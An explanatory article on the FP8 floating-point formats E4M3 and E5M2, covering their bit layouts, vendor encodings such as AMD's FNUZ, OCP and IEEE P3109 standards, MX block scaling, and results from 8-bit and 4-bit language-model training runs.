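# The FP8 number formats E4M3 and E5M2 and low-precision AI training

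## What are E4M3 and E5M2, and why are there two formats?

E4M3 and E5M2 are two floating-point formats, a binary form of scientific notation, that store a number in eight bits. Together they are called FP8. Engineers at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel proposed them in September 2022 for neural network arithmetic, which then mostly used 16-bit numbers. The choice of format affects how quickly and cheaply a developer can train a model. It also matters for regulation, because some laws depend on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and US export controls are based partly on the bit length of the numbers a chip multiplies.

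A neural network consists mostly of large arrays of numbers, called tensors. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The activations are the intermediate results produced as an input passes forward through the layers. The gradients are computed in a second pass, backward through the layers, and measure how a small change in each number would change the model's error. Most of the work in training is multiplying these tensors together, so the computing resources each multiplication uses matter a great deal.

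### Sign, exponent and mantissa

Scientific notation writes 0.35 as 3.5 × 10⁻¹. The binary version is 1.4 × 2⁻². A floating-point format stores such a number in three fields: one bit for the sign, a few bits for the exponent (which power of two) and the rest for the mantissa (how far the number lies between that power of two and the next). The digit before the point is always 1, so the format leaves it out and gains a bit. Blake, Orr and Luschi (2023), in *Unit Scaling*, give the rule for reading the fields back, where M is the number of mantissa bits:

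$$\text{value} = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\,\text{exponent field} - \text{bias}} \times \left(1 + \frac{\text{mantissa field}}{2^{M}}\right)$$

Subtracting the bias, a fixed constant, allows negative exponents even though the exponent field can hold only whole numbers from zero upward. Under IEEE 754, the general standard for floating-point arithmetic, the bias is 7 for a four-bit exponent and 15 for a five-bit one. The one exception to the formula is when the exponent field is all zeros. The implied 1 then becomes a 0, and the values descend in even steps to zero. These small values are called subnormal numbers.

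E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, while E5M2 has five exponent bits and two mantissa bits. An extra exponent bit roughly doubles the number of powers of two a format can represent, and an extra mantissa bit halves the gap between neighbouring values. Between 1 and 2, for example, E4M3 has steps of 0.125 and E5M2 has steps of 0.25. Blake and colleagues use the term clipping error for when a number lies outside a format's range, and rounding error for when it falls between two values the format can represent. Because the total is fixed at eight bits, moving a bit from the mantissa to the exponent reduces clipping error but increases rounding error.

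### What eight bits save

A model with 175 billion weights takes up 700 gigabytes of memory in 32-bit numbers, 350 in 16-bit numbers and 175 in FP8. Smaller numbers also take less time to move between memory and the arithmetic units, which for some operations takes longer than the arithmetic itself. The memory saving in training is smaller than these figures, because developers usually keep a master copy of the weights in a wider format and convert only the inputs of matrix multiplications to FP8.

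FP8 multipliers also take up less chip area. To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit multiplies the mantissas and only adds the exponents. According to Wang and Kanwar's article *BFloat16* (2019), the size of a multiplier grows with the square of the mantissa width. BF16, Google's 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits, is the usual baseline for training. Its multipliers are about half the size of those for FP16, the IEEE's 16-bit format, which has ten mantissa bits. By the same rule, E4M3, with three stored mantissa bits and an implied one, needs about a quarter of the multiplier area of BF16 (4² against 8²), and E5M2 needs about a seventh.

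A whole chip gains less than that because it must also sum the products, which it does in wider numbers. Floating-point adders need more circuitry than integer adders because they must first align the exponents, as *INT v.s. FP* (2025) explains in its hardware model. Here too, mantissa bits take more area and energy than exponent bits. *MIAO* (2026) varied the width of the running sums in a unit for a block-scaled variant of FP8. Cutting the mantissa from seven bits to five reduced the array's area by 12.7% and its energy by 13.9%, while cutting the exponent from eight bits to five reduced them by 2.6% and 0.9%.

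### The two layouts

*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defines the two formats. NaN, "not a number", is the code for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero.

| | E4M3 | E5M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent bias | 7 | 15 |
| Largest value | 1.75 × 2⁸ = 448 | 1.75 × 2¹⁵ = 57,344 |
| Smallest normal value | 2⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0156 | 2⁻¹⁴ ≈ 0.000061 |
| Smallest subnormal value | 2⁻⁹ ≈ 0.00195 | 2⁻¹⁶ ≈ 0.000015 |
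| Infinities | none | one per sign |
| NaN codes | one per sign | three per sign |

E5M2 follows IEEE 754 throughout. It is FP16 with the last eight mantissa bits cut off, which makes conversion between the two easy.

E4M3 departs from the IEEE 754 standard, which reserves every code whose exponent field is all ones for infinities and NaN. E4M3 has three mantissa bits, so this rule would reserve eight codes for each sign, and the largest finite number would be 240. Micikevicius and colleagues dropped infinity, kept a single NaN pattern, and gave the other seven codes to the numbers 256, 288, 320, 352, 384, 416 and 448. This extended the range from 17 powers of two to 18. E5M2 already spans 32 powers of two, and the same change would have added only three values, so they kept the standard's rule there. Because E4M3 has no infinity, a number too large for the format becomes either 448 (saturation)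 or NaN, depending on the conversion mode.

They could have reached 480 as well, by keeping one zero and one NaN in total in place of a positive and a negative version of each. They declined because the positive and negative codes would then no longer mirror each other. Programs can compare and sort IEEE numbers by treating their bits as integers, and existing software relies on that symmetry. A maximum 7% higher did not seem worth the breakage. (Graphcore, a British chip company, had gone the other way three months earlier: the formats of Noune, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *8-bit Numerical Formats for Deep Neural Networks*, have a single code for special values and no negative zero.)

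### Two numbers, rounded by hand

A weight of 0.35 equals 1.4 × 2⁻². Both formats can represent the exponent −2, which E4M3 stores as 5 (−2 plus a bias of 7) and E5M2 as 13 (−2 plus a bias of 15), but neither can represent 1.4 exactly. E4M3 has three mantissa bits, so it rounds 1.4 to the nearest eighth, 1.375, and stores the weight as 0.34375, an error of 1.8%. E5M2 has two mantissa bits, so it rounds to the nearest quarter, 1.5, and stores 0.375, an error of 7.1%. The complete codes are 0 0101 011 in E4M3 and 0 01101 10 in E5M2.

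A gradient of 0.0001 is about 1.638 × 2⁻¹⁴. The smallest positive number in E4M3 is nearly twenty times larger, so the gradient rounds to zero and its contribution to training is lost. E5M2 has the exponent −14, so it can keep the gradient by rounding 1.638 to 1.75. The stored value is about 0.000107, which is 6.8% too high.

Multiplying the gradient by a scaling factor, here 4,096 (2¹²), before conversion brings it into E4M3's range. The scaled value is 0.4096, or 1.638 × 2⁻², which E4M3 rounds to 1.625 × 2⁻² = 0.40625. Dividing by 4,096 afterwards gives 0.0000992, an error of 0.8%. In E5M2 with the same factor, the mantissa still rounds to 1.75 and the error is still 6.8%, because scaling helps only with range.

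With a scaling factor, E4M3 is better than E5M2 for a single number, but a tensor holds millions of numbers and the same factor has to apply to all of them. If the same tensor contains a gradient of 1, multiplying it by 4,096 pushes it far above E4M3's maximum of 448. It is then stored as 448, and dividing by the factor gives 0.109 instead of 1. If the software instead picks the factor so that the largest value in the tensor lands exactly on the format's maximum, E4M3 still rounds to zero everything smaller than about one 459,000th of that value. For E5M2 the fraction is about one 7.5-billionth. The case for a second format therefore depends on how widely the values within one tensor spread.

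### How researchers arrived at the split

The first 8-bit floating-point training, described in IBM's *Training Deep Neural Networks with 8-bit Floating Point Numbers* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2018), used a single 8-bit format with five exponent bits and two mantissa bits, the same layout as the later E5M2. The researchers multiplied the model's loss, the measure of its error, by 1,000 before the backward pass, which enlarged every gradient by the same factor. Their version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had a final test error of 28.28%, against 27.86% in 32-bit arithmetic. They summed products in 16 bits, but a small number added to a large running total can fall below the last mantissa bit and disappear. In one of their tests, a simple sum stopped growing after 4,096 terms. They solved this by adding the products in chunks of 64 and then adding the chunk totals. On a test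 chip, the resulting FP8 circuits were two to four times as efficient as FP16 ones.

At Intel, Mellempudi, Das and colleagues (2019), in *Mixed Precision Training With 8-bit Floating Point*, chose the same layout after several failed experiments with others, and kept the sums in 32 bits. ResNet-50 failed to converge with a loss multiplier of 1,000, lost 2.3% accuracy at 4,000 and trained fully at 10,000. They attribute the need for a larger multiplier to the format's smaller range of subnormal numbers. FP16 also has five exponent bits, but its ten mantissa bits allow subnormals as small as about 0.00000006. With two mantissa bits, the smallest subnormal is 256 times larger. It is less clear why 1,000 was enough at IBM, and the results are hard to compare directly because the two groups differed in both rounding and summation.

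The single format did not work well for every network. In IBM's 2019 follow-up, *Hybrid 8-bit Floating Point (HFP8) Training and Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Choi and colleagues found that MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, lost about 1% accuracy, and narrower versions of it lost 2 to 3%. A translation model converged slowly and scored worse. They moved one bit from the exponent to the mantissa, for the forward pass only, and this recovered most of the lost accuracy. They also converted networks already trained in 32 bits, adjusting some normalisation statistics but not retraining. MobileNetV2 then scored 71.37% with three mantissa bits and 70.31% with two, against 71.81% before conversion. They argue that weights and activations need precision, because every rounding error in them feeds into the output, while gradients need range. Supporting both layouts made the arithmetic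 units only 5% larger.

In their 2022 proposal, Micikevicius and colleagues recommended E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients as a default, noting that some networks train well with only one of the two formats. *Efficient Post-training Quantization with FP8 Formats* (Shen, Mellempudi and colleagues, 2023) supports using E4M3 for weights and activations. Mellempudi is also an author of the 2022 proposal. The 2023 team converted 75 trained network architectures to 8 bits and found that 92.6% of test workloads stayed within 1% of their original accuracy with E4M3, compared with 74.9% with E5M2. On image models, though, a format with three exponent bits and four mantissa bits did slightly better than E4M3, so E4M3's four exponent bits and three mantissa bits are a compromise across kinds of network.

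The companies also wanted a common format, so that a model trained on one maker's chip could run on another's without conversion, as Burgess and Ha (2022) wrote in Arm's announcement of the proposal, *Arm supports FP8*. NVIDIA had already built the formats into its Hopper chips, and the three companies published the specification licence-free. A wider group of companies later made it an Open Compute Project standard.

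### Why the scaling stayed in software

Multiplying the loss by a factor scales all gradients by that same factor, which worked for FP16. According to *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine*, the documentation for NVIDIA's training library, this is not enough for FP8 because the formats can cover the values of any one tensor, but not those of all tensors under the same factor. Each tensor therefore gets its own scaling factor.

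To scale a tensor, the software finds its largest magnitude, divides the format's maximum by it, multiplies every value by the result and rounds to the nearest FP8 number. If the largest gradient is 0.02, the factor for E4M3 is 448 / 0.02 = 22,400. After the matrix multiplication, the software undoes the scaling once for each finished sum, so the extra arithmetic is negligible. Finding the maximum is the slow step, because the chip has to read the whole tensor once for the maximum and again for the conversion. NVIDIA's library therefore also offers delayed scaling, which calculates the factor from the maxima of earlier training steps. This avoids the extra read, but a tensor that suddenly grows will overflow.

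A designer could instead have made the exponent bias adjustable in hardware. Raising the bias by one halves every value a format can represent, so changing the bias has the same effect as scaling by a power of two. Sun and colleagues had used a fixed shift of this kind, raising the bias of their forward format by four. This lowered its maximum from 480 to 30 and let it represent smaller weights.

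Micikevicius and colleagues tested whether one bias could work for a whole network. They took a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained in BF16, and converted it to E4M3 without further training. In BF16, the model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 10.19. When they converted only the inputs of matrix multiplications, several biases between 7 and 10 matched that score. They then also converted the residual connections, the paths that add a layer's input back to its output, which saves more memory traffic. No single bias was good enough for this, and a bias of 7 gave a perplexity of 12.59. Separately calibrated scaling factors gave 10.44.

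This rules out one fixed bias for every tensor, but not a bias that the hardware sets for each tensor, which would do nearly the same thing as their scaling factors. They argue that scaling factors are more flexible, because a scaling factor can be any real number, while a bias can only scale by a power of two. This advantage is modest. Scaling by a power of two can still place the largest value in a tensor between 224 and 448, so at most one of the 18 powers of two in E4M3's range goes unused.

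*FP8 Quantization* (2022), which appeared a month before the joint proposal, argued against any fixed format of this kind. It found that many networks do better with more mantissa bits and with a separate exponent bias for each channel, a slice of a tensor. The study considered accuracy but not hardware cost, and mantissa bits are the ones that take up chip area. A bias per channel is easier to provide, since software can give each channel its own scaling factor without changing E4M3 or E5M2.

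## Which chips and standards use them, and what do the MX formats add?

By the end of 2023, NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all had chips with FP8 arithmetic, but the same byte could represent different numbers on different chips. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes shared hardware specifications, standardized what each byte represents in June 2023. Three months later it published the MX formats, which split a tensor into blocks of 32 values and give each block its own scaling factor.

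### Peak rates and what chips reach in practice

The rates below are theoretical peaks in trillions of floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s).

| Chip | 16-bit | FP8 | Largest E4M3 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 448 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 2,615 | 240 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 432 | 865 | 240 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 1,835 | 1,835 | 448 |

The H100 rates come from the news article *Intel Gaudi's third and final hurrah is an AI accelerator* (2024), the MI300X rates from an AMD white paper on the chip's architecture, and the Gaudi rates from an Intel technical paper (2024). All are dense rates, meaning the chip multiplies every number. NVIDIA advertised the H100 at nearly 4,000 TFLOP/s in FP8, but that rate requires sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros. Developers seldom use sparsity for language models because forcing enough weights to zero reduces accuracy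 and the speedups are limited.

Halving the bits from BF16 to FP8 doubles the peak rate on three of these chips, but Gaudi 3's matrix units have the same peak rate in both formats. FP8 still saves memory and data-transfer time there. Intel (2025) later lowered Gaudi 3's stated peak rate to 1,678 TFLOP/s for both formats.

Peak rates are also a poor guide to how much faster one chip will be than another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8*, multiplied square FP8 matrices on an H100 and a Gaudi 2, with one scaling factor per row. The H100's best result was 1,168 TFLOP/s, 59% of its peak, and Gaudi 2's was 817, or 94%. The H100's peak is 2.3 times Gaudi 2's, but its best result was only 1.4 times as high. The H100 was drawing 690 of its permitted 700 watts at the time, so power may well have been the limit. Gaudi 2 was faster on the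 smallest matrices.

The two chips also add up products with different precision. Gaudi 2 keeps its running sums in 32 bits, while the H100's FP8 units keep about 14. Software on the H100 that needs more precision has to move partial sums to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which takes time.

Intel's Gaudi chips have an adjustable exponent bias, which the designers of E4M3 and E5M2 had left out in favour of scaling in software. Lee, Markovich-Golan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Faster Inference of LLMs using FP8 on the Intel Gaudi* that if the scaling factors of both input tensors are powers of two, the chip shifts the exponent bias instead of multiplying by them. Gaudi 2 offers four settings, and Gaudi 3 any power of two from 2⁻³² to 2³¹. The gain is small, with Gaudi 2's E4M3 rate rising from 822 to 852 TFLOP/s on the largest matrices that Kim and colleagues tried. The method also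 works only with a single scaling factor per tensor, not with finer scaling.

### One byte, two meanings

The largest E4M3 value is 240 on both Gaudi 2 and the MI300 series, but for unrelated reasons. Gaudi 2 follows the IEEE 754 rule on reserved codes, so its E4M3 codes have the same values as the H100's up to 240, but it lacks the H100's seven larger values. Intel switched to the version with a maximum of 448 in Gaudi 3.

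AMD's MI300 chips use a different encoding, FNUZ, short for "finite, NaN, unsigned zero". It has no infinities and only one zero, and its only NaN uses the code that would otherwise be negative zero. The exponent bias is one higher, at 8 for E4M3 and 16 for E5M2. FNUZ E4M3 spans 18 powers of two, as the common version does, but the whole range is one power of two lower. ONNX's *Float stored in 8 bits*, part of the documentation of a file format for exchanging models, traces the variant to Graphcore, where Noune and colleagues proposed it in 2022. AMD and Qualcomm later backed it.

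The difference shows up in single bytes, written here in hexadecimal, a two-digit shorthand for eight bits:

| Byte | Bits | Common E4M3 | E4M3 on the MI300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0 0111 000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 7E | 0 1111 110 | 448 | 224 |
| 7F | 0 1111 111 | NaN | 240 |
| 80 | 1 0000 000 | −0 | NaN |

If someone copies E4M3 weights from an H100 to an MI300X without converting them, every ordinary weight comes out at half its value. Tiny negative weights that were rounded to zero in the original conversion to FP8 become NaN, because they are stored as negative zero (the byte 0x80), which the MI300X reads as NaN. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so a single one can ruin a whole row of outputs. Software can correct both problems exactly by replacing every 0x80 with 0x00 and adjusting the tensor's scaling factor to double the results.

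AMD's documents conflict on which FP8 encoding the MI300 uses. The white paper describes it as the Open Compute Project's, but AMD's page for programmers, *Data types and precision support*, describes it as FNUZ and warns that it differs from the H100's. The programmers' page is more reliable, because sample code on another AMD page, *FP8 Numbers*, selects the FNUZ type on an MI300 and then checks the chip's conversions against the CPU's.

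AMD dropped FNUZ after one generation. Its MI350 data-centre chips and RX 9070 graphics cards use the common encoding. *Add OCP FP8 support for new hardware* (Halilčević, 2025), a change to compiler software, describes the new chips as keeping the old instruction codes. The same instruction therefore reads the byte 0x38 as 0.5 on an MI300 and as 1.0 on its successor, so the compiler has to track which chip it is compiling for.

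### OFP8 and the IEEE's rival draft

The common encoding is called OFP8. *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues, 2023) adopted E4M3 and E5M2 unchanged from the 2022 proposal. Staff from NVIDIA, Intel, Arm, Google, AMD and Meta wrote the specification, and the Open Compute Project approved it on 20 June 2023. Months later, AMD launched a chip that used a different encoding, which is not very surprising because chips take years to design.

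OFP8 defines only what each code means and how to convert 16-bit and 32-bit numbers to OFP8, with rounding to the nearest value and a choice between saturating and overflowing. It doesn't cover arithmetic, the choice of scaling factors or conversion from other 8-bit formats. Two compliant chips with identical weights can therefore give slightly different outputs, for instance because they sum products at different widths.

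In December 2023 an AMD engineer corrected the exponent biases in the list of definitions, but the version number stayed at 1.0. The project published revision 1.1 in June 2026. The two encodings appear to be the same in both revisions, since *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) cites both and gives one description of the formats.

The IEEE is developing its own standard more slowly. Its working group P3109 has submitted a draft for formal approval, and Lemieux and Overton, both members, expect a standard in 2027. The draft covers formats of any width from three bits up. Unlike OFP8, it also specifies arithmetic, so a compliant chip or library must provide operations such as addition and multiplication.

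IEEE Working Group P3109's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (2026) defines formats that are not compatible with OFP8. They have one zero, and their single NaN takes the code that would otherwise be negative zero. The code for 1.0 is always halfway through the positive range, which is hexadecimal 40 in every signed 8-bit format. The FNUZ formats make the same choices. Comparing the definitions shows that P3109's counterpart of E4M3, in the version without infinities, matches the MI300's E4M3 on all 256 codes. AMD has moved away from this encoding, which the IEEE may be about to standardise.

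*An Update Regarding the Exponent Bias* (Overton, 2025) reports that the group voted in April 2025 to adopt the same bias as OFP8, then reversed the decision in July. Overton's textbook went to press between the two decisions and has the wrong table. One argument for the higher bias is that it makes the smallest and largest exponents symmetric, at −7 and 7, where IEEE 754 rules would give −6 and 7. Chipmakers seem unlikely to give up compatibility for this symmetry. Lemieux and Overton themselves write that a new format needs compelling advantages to justify switching from those already in use.

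### How an MX block works

OFP8 left scaling to the software, and one scale factor per tensor is not enough when the tensor's values spread too widely. The *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by giving each block of 32 values its own scale factor. An outlier then affects the scaling of only the 31 other values in its block. People from Microsoft, AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and Qualcomm wrote the specification.

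Take a block whose largest magnitude is 0.02 and which also contains the value 0.0001. To store it with E4M3 elements, the software or the chip does the following:

1. It rounds the largest magnitude down to a power of two. For 0.02 this is 2⁻⁶.
2. It divides by the largest power of two in the element format, 2⁸ for E4M3. The result, 2⁻¹⁴, is the block's scale.
3. It divides all 32 values by the scale and rounds each one. The 0.02 becomes 327.68, which rounds to 320, and the 0.0001 becomes 1.638, which rounds to 1.625.
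4. To recover the values it multiplies by the scale, which gives 0.0195 and 0.0000992.

(An MX scale is the number that restores the values, so it is the inverse of a scaling factor as used so far.)

The scale takes up eight bits, all of them exponent. This format is called E8M0, and it covers powers of two from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷, with one code left over to mark a whole block as NaN. That is about the range of a 32-bit number, so blocks within a tensor can differ enormously in size. Powers of two also make the arithmetic cheap. To multiply block A by block B, the chip sums the 32 products of their elements P and applies the two scales X once at the end:

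$$A \cdot B = X_A X_B \sum_{i=1}^{32} P_{A,i}\, P_{B,i}$$

Multiplying by the scales only means adding to an exponent.

The rule for choosing the scale can produce values too large for the element format. If the largest magnitude is 0.03 instead of 0.02, step 1 still gives 2⁻⁶, and step 3 gives 491.5. E4M3 stops at 448, so the stored value is 9% too low. With 4-bit elements, the loss can reach 25%. Rouhani and colleagues require some way of converting values into blocks but only recommend this rule, so implementers can choose the scale differently.

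Besides FP8, the specification defines two 6-bit element formats, E3M2 and E2M3, a 4-bit format, E2M1, and an 8-bit integer format, MXINT8. E2M1 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. With E2M1 elements, the scale in the example block would be 2⁻⁸. Dividing 0.02 by the scale gives 5.12, which rounds to 6. Multiplying by the scale again gives 0.0234, which is 17% too high. The 0.0001 rounds to zero.

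NVIDIA helped write the MX specification and then designed its own 4-bit format, NVFP4. It uses the same E2M1 elements but puts only 16 in each block and stores the scale in E4M3. With three mantissa bits, the scale can come within about 6% of any target, while a power of two can miss by much more. In the example, the ideal scale is 0.02 / 6, or about 0.0033, which maps the largest value onto 6. E4M3 can't hold a number that small at full precision, so NVFP4 adds one 32-bit factor for the whole tensor to bring the block scales into range.

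Some coarseness remains because E2M1 has no values between 4 and 6, so a value at five sixths of the block's maximum is badly rounded however good the scale is. Lemieux and Overton mention that scaling some blocks to a maximum of 4 partly remedies this.

A scale adds fewer bits per value when more values share it. An MXFP8 block has 32 elements of 8 bits each and one 8-bit scale, for a total of 264 bits. The last column applies each format to a model with 175 billion weights.

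| Format | Values per block | Scale | Bits per value | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 32 | E8M0 | 8.25 | 180 GB |
| MXFP6 | 32 | E8M0 | 6.25 | 137 GB |
| MXFP4 | 32 | E8M0 | 4.25 | 93 GB |
| NVFP4 | 16 | E4M3, plus one 32-bit factor per tensor | 4.5 | 98 GB |

### Chips with block scaling

None of the four chips in the first table applies block scales in hardware. NVIDIA added hardware support in its Blackwell generation, for blocks of 16 or 32 values with 8-, 6- or 4-bit elements. AMD's MI350 handles 6-bit and 4-bit elements as well as FP8. According to ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, AMD used extra transistors to run 6-bit numbers through the fast 4-bit circuits instead of reusing the FP8 circuits.

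Huawei announced its Ascend 950 chips in September 2025, for release in 2026. They support FP8, MXFP8, MXFP4 and HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format. The company gave peak rates of 1,000 TFLOP/s at 8 bits and 2,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits.

In June 2026, the Khronos Group (2026), which maintains open standards for graphics and parallel computing, approved an extension that adds the MX data types to SPIR-V, an intermediate language that many graphics drivers accept.

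### Would integers have been better?

Before FP8, the usual 8-bit format for running trained models (inference) was INT8, which stores evenly spaced whole numbers and needs simpler adders. *FP8 versus INT8 for Efficient Deep Learning Inference* (van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2023) estimated that FP8 arithmetic units are 50% to 180% less efficient than INT8 units. A figure above 100% only makes sense as added circuitry, so an FP8 unit would need roughly 1.5 to 2.8 times as much as an INT8 unit. The paper concluded that FP8 might be good for training but did not justify dedicated hardware for inference.

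The main argument for FP8 is its accuracy. In their 2022 proposal, Micikevicius and colleagues converted models trained in 16 bits to E4M3 and INT8 without retraining. BERT Base, a small language model, scored 88.19 on a question-answering test before conversion, 88.09 in E4M3 and 76.89 in INT8. For a GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 10.19 to 10.29 in E4M3 and to 12.74 in INT8. In the larger study by Shen and colleagues at Intel, 92.6% of workloads stayed within 1% of their original accuracy in E4M3, compared with 65.9% in INT8.

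These results do not contradict the Qualcomm estimate, because they measure errors after a quick conversion, while the estimate compares circuitry. Quick conversion can cause large errors in INT8 because a few very large activations widen the gaps between its evenly spaced steps, so most other values round to zero or close to it. Developers can often fix this by retraining the model with the rounding in place, a step that FP8 lets them skip. The Qualcomm estimate also covers only arithmetic units, not whole chips. The MI300X has the same peak rate in INT8 and FP8, so choosing integers gives its buyers no gain in peak speed, although a chip without any FP8 support might have had room for more integer units.

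Block scaling has reopened the choice between integer and floating-point elements. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) compared the two inside small blocks and found that MXINT8 beats MXFP8 on both accuracy and hardware efficiency, while floating point usually stays ahead at 4 bits. A likely reason for the 8-bit result is that 32 neighbouring values rarely differ as much as the values in a whole tensor, so E4M3's exponent bits are less useful, and an integer format can use those bits for precision.

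## Can large models be trained in 8 bits, or in 4, without losing quality?

Large language models trained in FP8 nearly match the quality of those trained in BF16. In the best-documented comparisons, their loss stays within 0.25% of the BF16 loss. In 4 bits the gap is mostly between 0.8% and 2%, and developers have to keep some layers at 16 bits. Several earlier FP8 recipes failed, some only after the model had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so short tests are weak evidence that a recipe works.

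### One training step in FP8

Only part of the work in "FP8 training" is in FP8. For a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, a typical step runs as follows:

1. The optimiser, the software that updates the weights, holds a master copy of them in 32 bits.
2. In the forward pass, the software scales the weights and the incoming activations and converts both to E4M3.
3. The chip multiplies the two FP8 tensors and adds up the products in a wider format. The software divides each finished sum by the two scaling factors and passes the result on in BF16.
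4. In the backward pass, the software converts the gradient that reaches the layer to FP8, usually E5M2 in the early recipes. The chip multiplies it by the weights, which gives the gradient for the layer before, and by the stored activations, which gives the gradient for this layer's own weights.
5. The optimiser updates the master copy, and the next step starts with a fresh conversion.

The master copy is necessary because a single update is usually far smaller than the gap between neighbouring FP8 values. The E4M3 values nearest 0.35 are 0.34375 and 0.375. If a weight is stored only in E4M3 and each update adds 0.0001, the result rounds back to 0.34375 every time. A 32-bit master weight that starts at 0.35 accumulates the updates. After 94 of them, it passes the midpoint between the two E4M3 values, and its FP8 copy changes to 0.375.

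Most recipes convert only the linear layers to low precision. The embeddings (which turn tokens into lists of numbers), the normalisation layers and the optimiser's update stay at 16 or 32 bits. The core of attention, the operation through which each token draws on other tokens, also stays at 16 or 32 bits. *Delta-Matching* (2026) describes reliable 8-bit training of the attention core as an unsettled problem, even though FP8 code exists for both the forward and backward passes.

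Operations outside FP8 take as long as before, and scaling and conversion add work. *Delta-Matching* reports that matrix multiplications run about 1.7 times as fast in FP8 on NVIDIA's Hopper chips. If these multiplications take 60% of a training step in BF16, the step shrinks to 40% + 60% / 1.7, or 75% of its original length, and training runs 1.33 times as fast. Even if the multiplications ran twice as fast, training would run only 1.43 times as fast.

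### The 2022 tests

In their 2022 proposal, Micikevicius and colleagues trained image, translation and language models with the same settings as the 16-bit versions. These were the final perplexities of their GPT language models:

| Parameters | 16-bit | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 19.14 | 19.24 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.62 | 10.66 |
| 5 billion | 8.94 | 8.98 |
| 22 billion | 7.21 | 7.24 |
| 175 billion (at 75% of training) | 6.65 | 6.68 |

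"FP8 Formats for Deep Learning" compares the largest model at 75% of training because the BF16 run had not finished, and it attributes all the differences to run-to-run noise. But FP8 was slightly worse at all five sizes, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times, so a small real drop in quality seems likely. Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the perplexity gap at 175 billion parameters corresponds to a difference of about 0.24% in loss.

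MobileNet v2 was the only one of 13 image networks whose accuracy fell by more than the noise, from 71.65% to 71.04%. This small network had also lost accuracy in IBM's single 8-bit format.

In these runs, software rounded each input of a matrix multiplication to an FP8 value, then converted it back to 16 bits before multiplying, so the chip did no FP8 arithmetic. This isolated the effect of rounding the inputs and made the large runs practical, since emulating the arithmetic would have been too slow. The runs could not show how much time FP8 saves, or what happens when a chip keeps its running sums at low precision, as the H100 does at about 14 bits.

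### What longer runs on real chips found

In *FP8-LM* (2023), Peng, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft trained GPT models of up to 175 billion parameters on H100s. NVIDIA's library used FP8 only inside matrix multiplications, which left most of the memory use and network traffic unchanged, so the Microsoft team extended FP8 to storage and communication. Adam, the usual optimiser, takes 16 bytes per parameter: four each for the master weight, the gradient, a running average of the gradient and a running average of its square. The team reduced this to six bytes. The gradient and its average could be stored in FP8, but the master weight and the average of squares needed 16 bits. The squares of small gradients are even smaller, and many would round to zero in FP8.

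Averaging gradients across many chips was also a problem, because dividing by the number of chips before adding pushed values towards zero, while dividing afterwards made the sum overflow. Peng and colleagues scaled the gradients by a factor that halves when more than 0.001% of values hit the format's maximum and otherwise grows slowly. They reported the same quality as BF16 without changing any settings.

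Earlier FP8 runs covered at most 100 billion tokens, according to *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model of the Llama 2 design on Intel's Gaudi 2 chips, using E4M3 in the forward pass, E5M2 in the backward pass, and delayed scaling. After about 200 billion tokens the FP8 run diverged, meaning its loss climbed instead of falling, while the comparison run in BF16 continued normally.

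They traced the failure to SwiGLU, a component of many language models that multiplies two projections of the same input x:

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = (x \cdot w_1)\,(x \cdot w_2)\,\sigma(x \cdot w_2)$$

Here w₁ and w₂ are lists of weights, and σ is a function that approaches 1 for large inputs. If w₁ and w₂ point in the same direction, doubling a large input roughly quadruples the output. Fishman and colleagues proved that when inputs to σ are large, the usual penalty on large weights drives w₁ and w₂ towards identical or opposite directions. In their training run, the correlation between w₁ and w₂ rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens. This caused activation spikes that were too sudden for delayed scaling to handle.

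Leaving only SwiGLU's output in BF16 was enough to make training converge, which is good evidence for this explanation. The output could also stay in FP8 if each channel had its own scaling factor. A model trained this way on up to 2 trillion tokens matched BF16 training on the paper's benchmarks.

FP8 training can also fail late when the scaling factors are up to date. *Apertus* (2025) describes switching the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open multilingual model, to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens, with each scaling factor computed from the current tensor. Training sped up by 26% and the loss rose by only about 0.01. After another 300 billion tokens the loss rose much further, and the developers went back to BF16. In separate work, they reordered the normalisation layers, which reduced the outliers and made FP8 training more stable.

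Model size matters as well as training length. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports that a 13-billion-parameter model of standard design failed to converge properly in FP8, while a redesigned version trained without loss of quality. The redesign keeps values at a steady size from the start, so it can use fixed scaling factors.

### Why block scaling made E5M2 largely unnecessary

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 with finer scaling, using a separate scaling factor for each run of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of weights. According to *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), earlier recipes used one factor per row at the finest and E5M2 in the backward pass, while DeepSeek-V3 used E4M3 in both passes. To work around the H100's narrow running sums, DeepSeek's software moves the partial sums into 32-bit arithmetic after every four matrix instructions.

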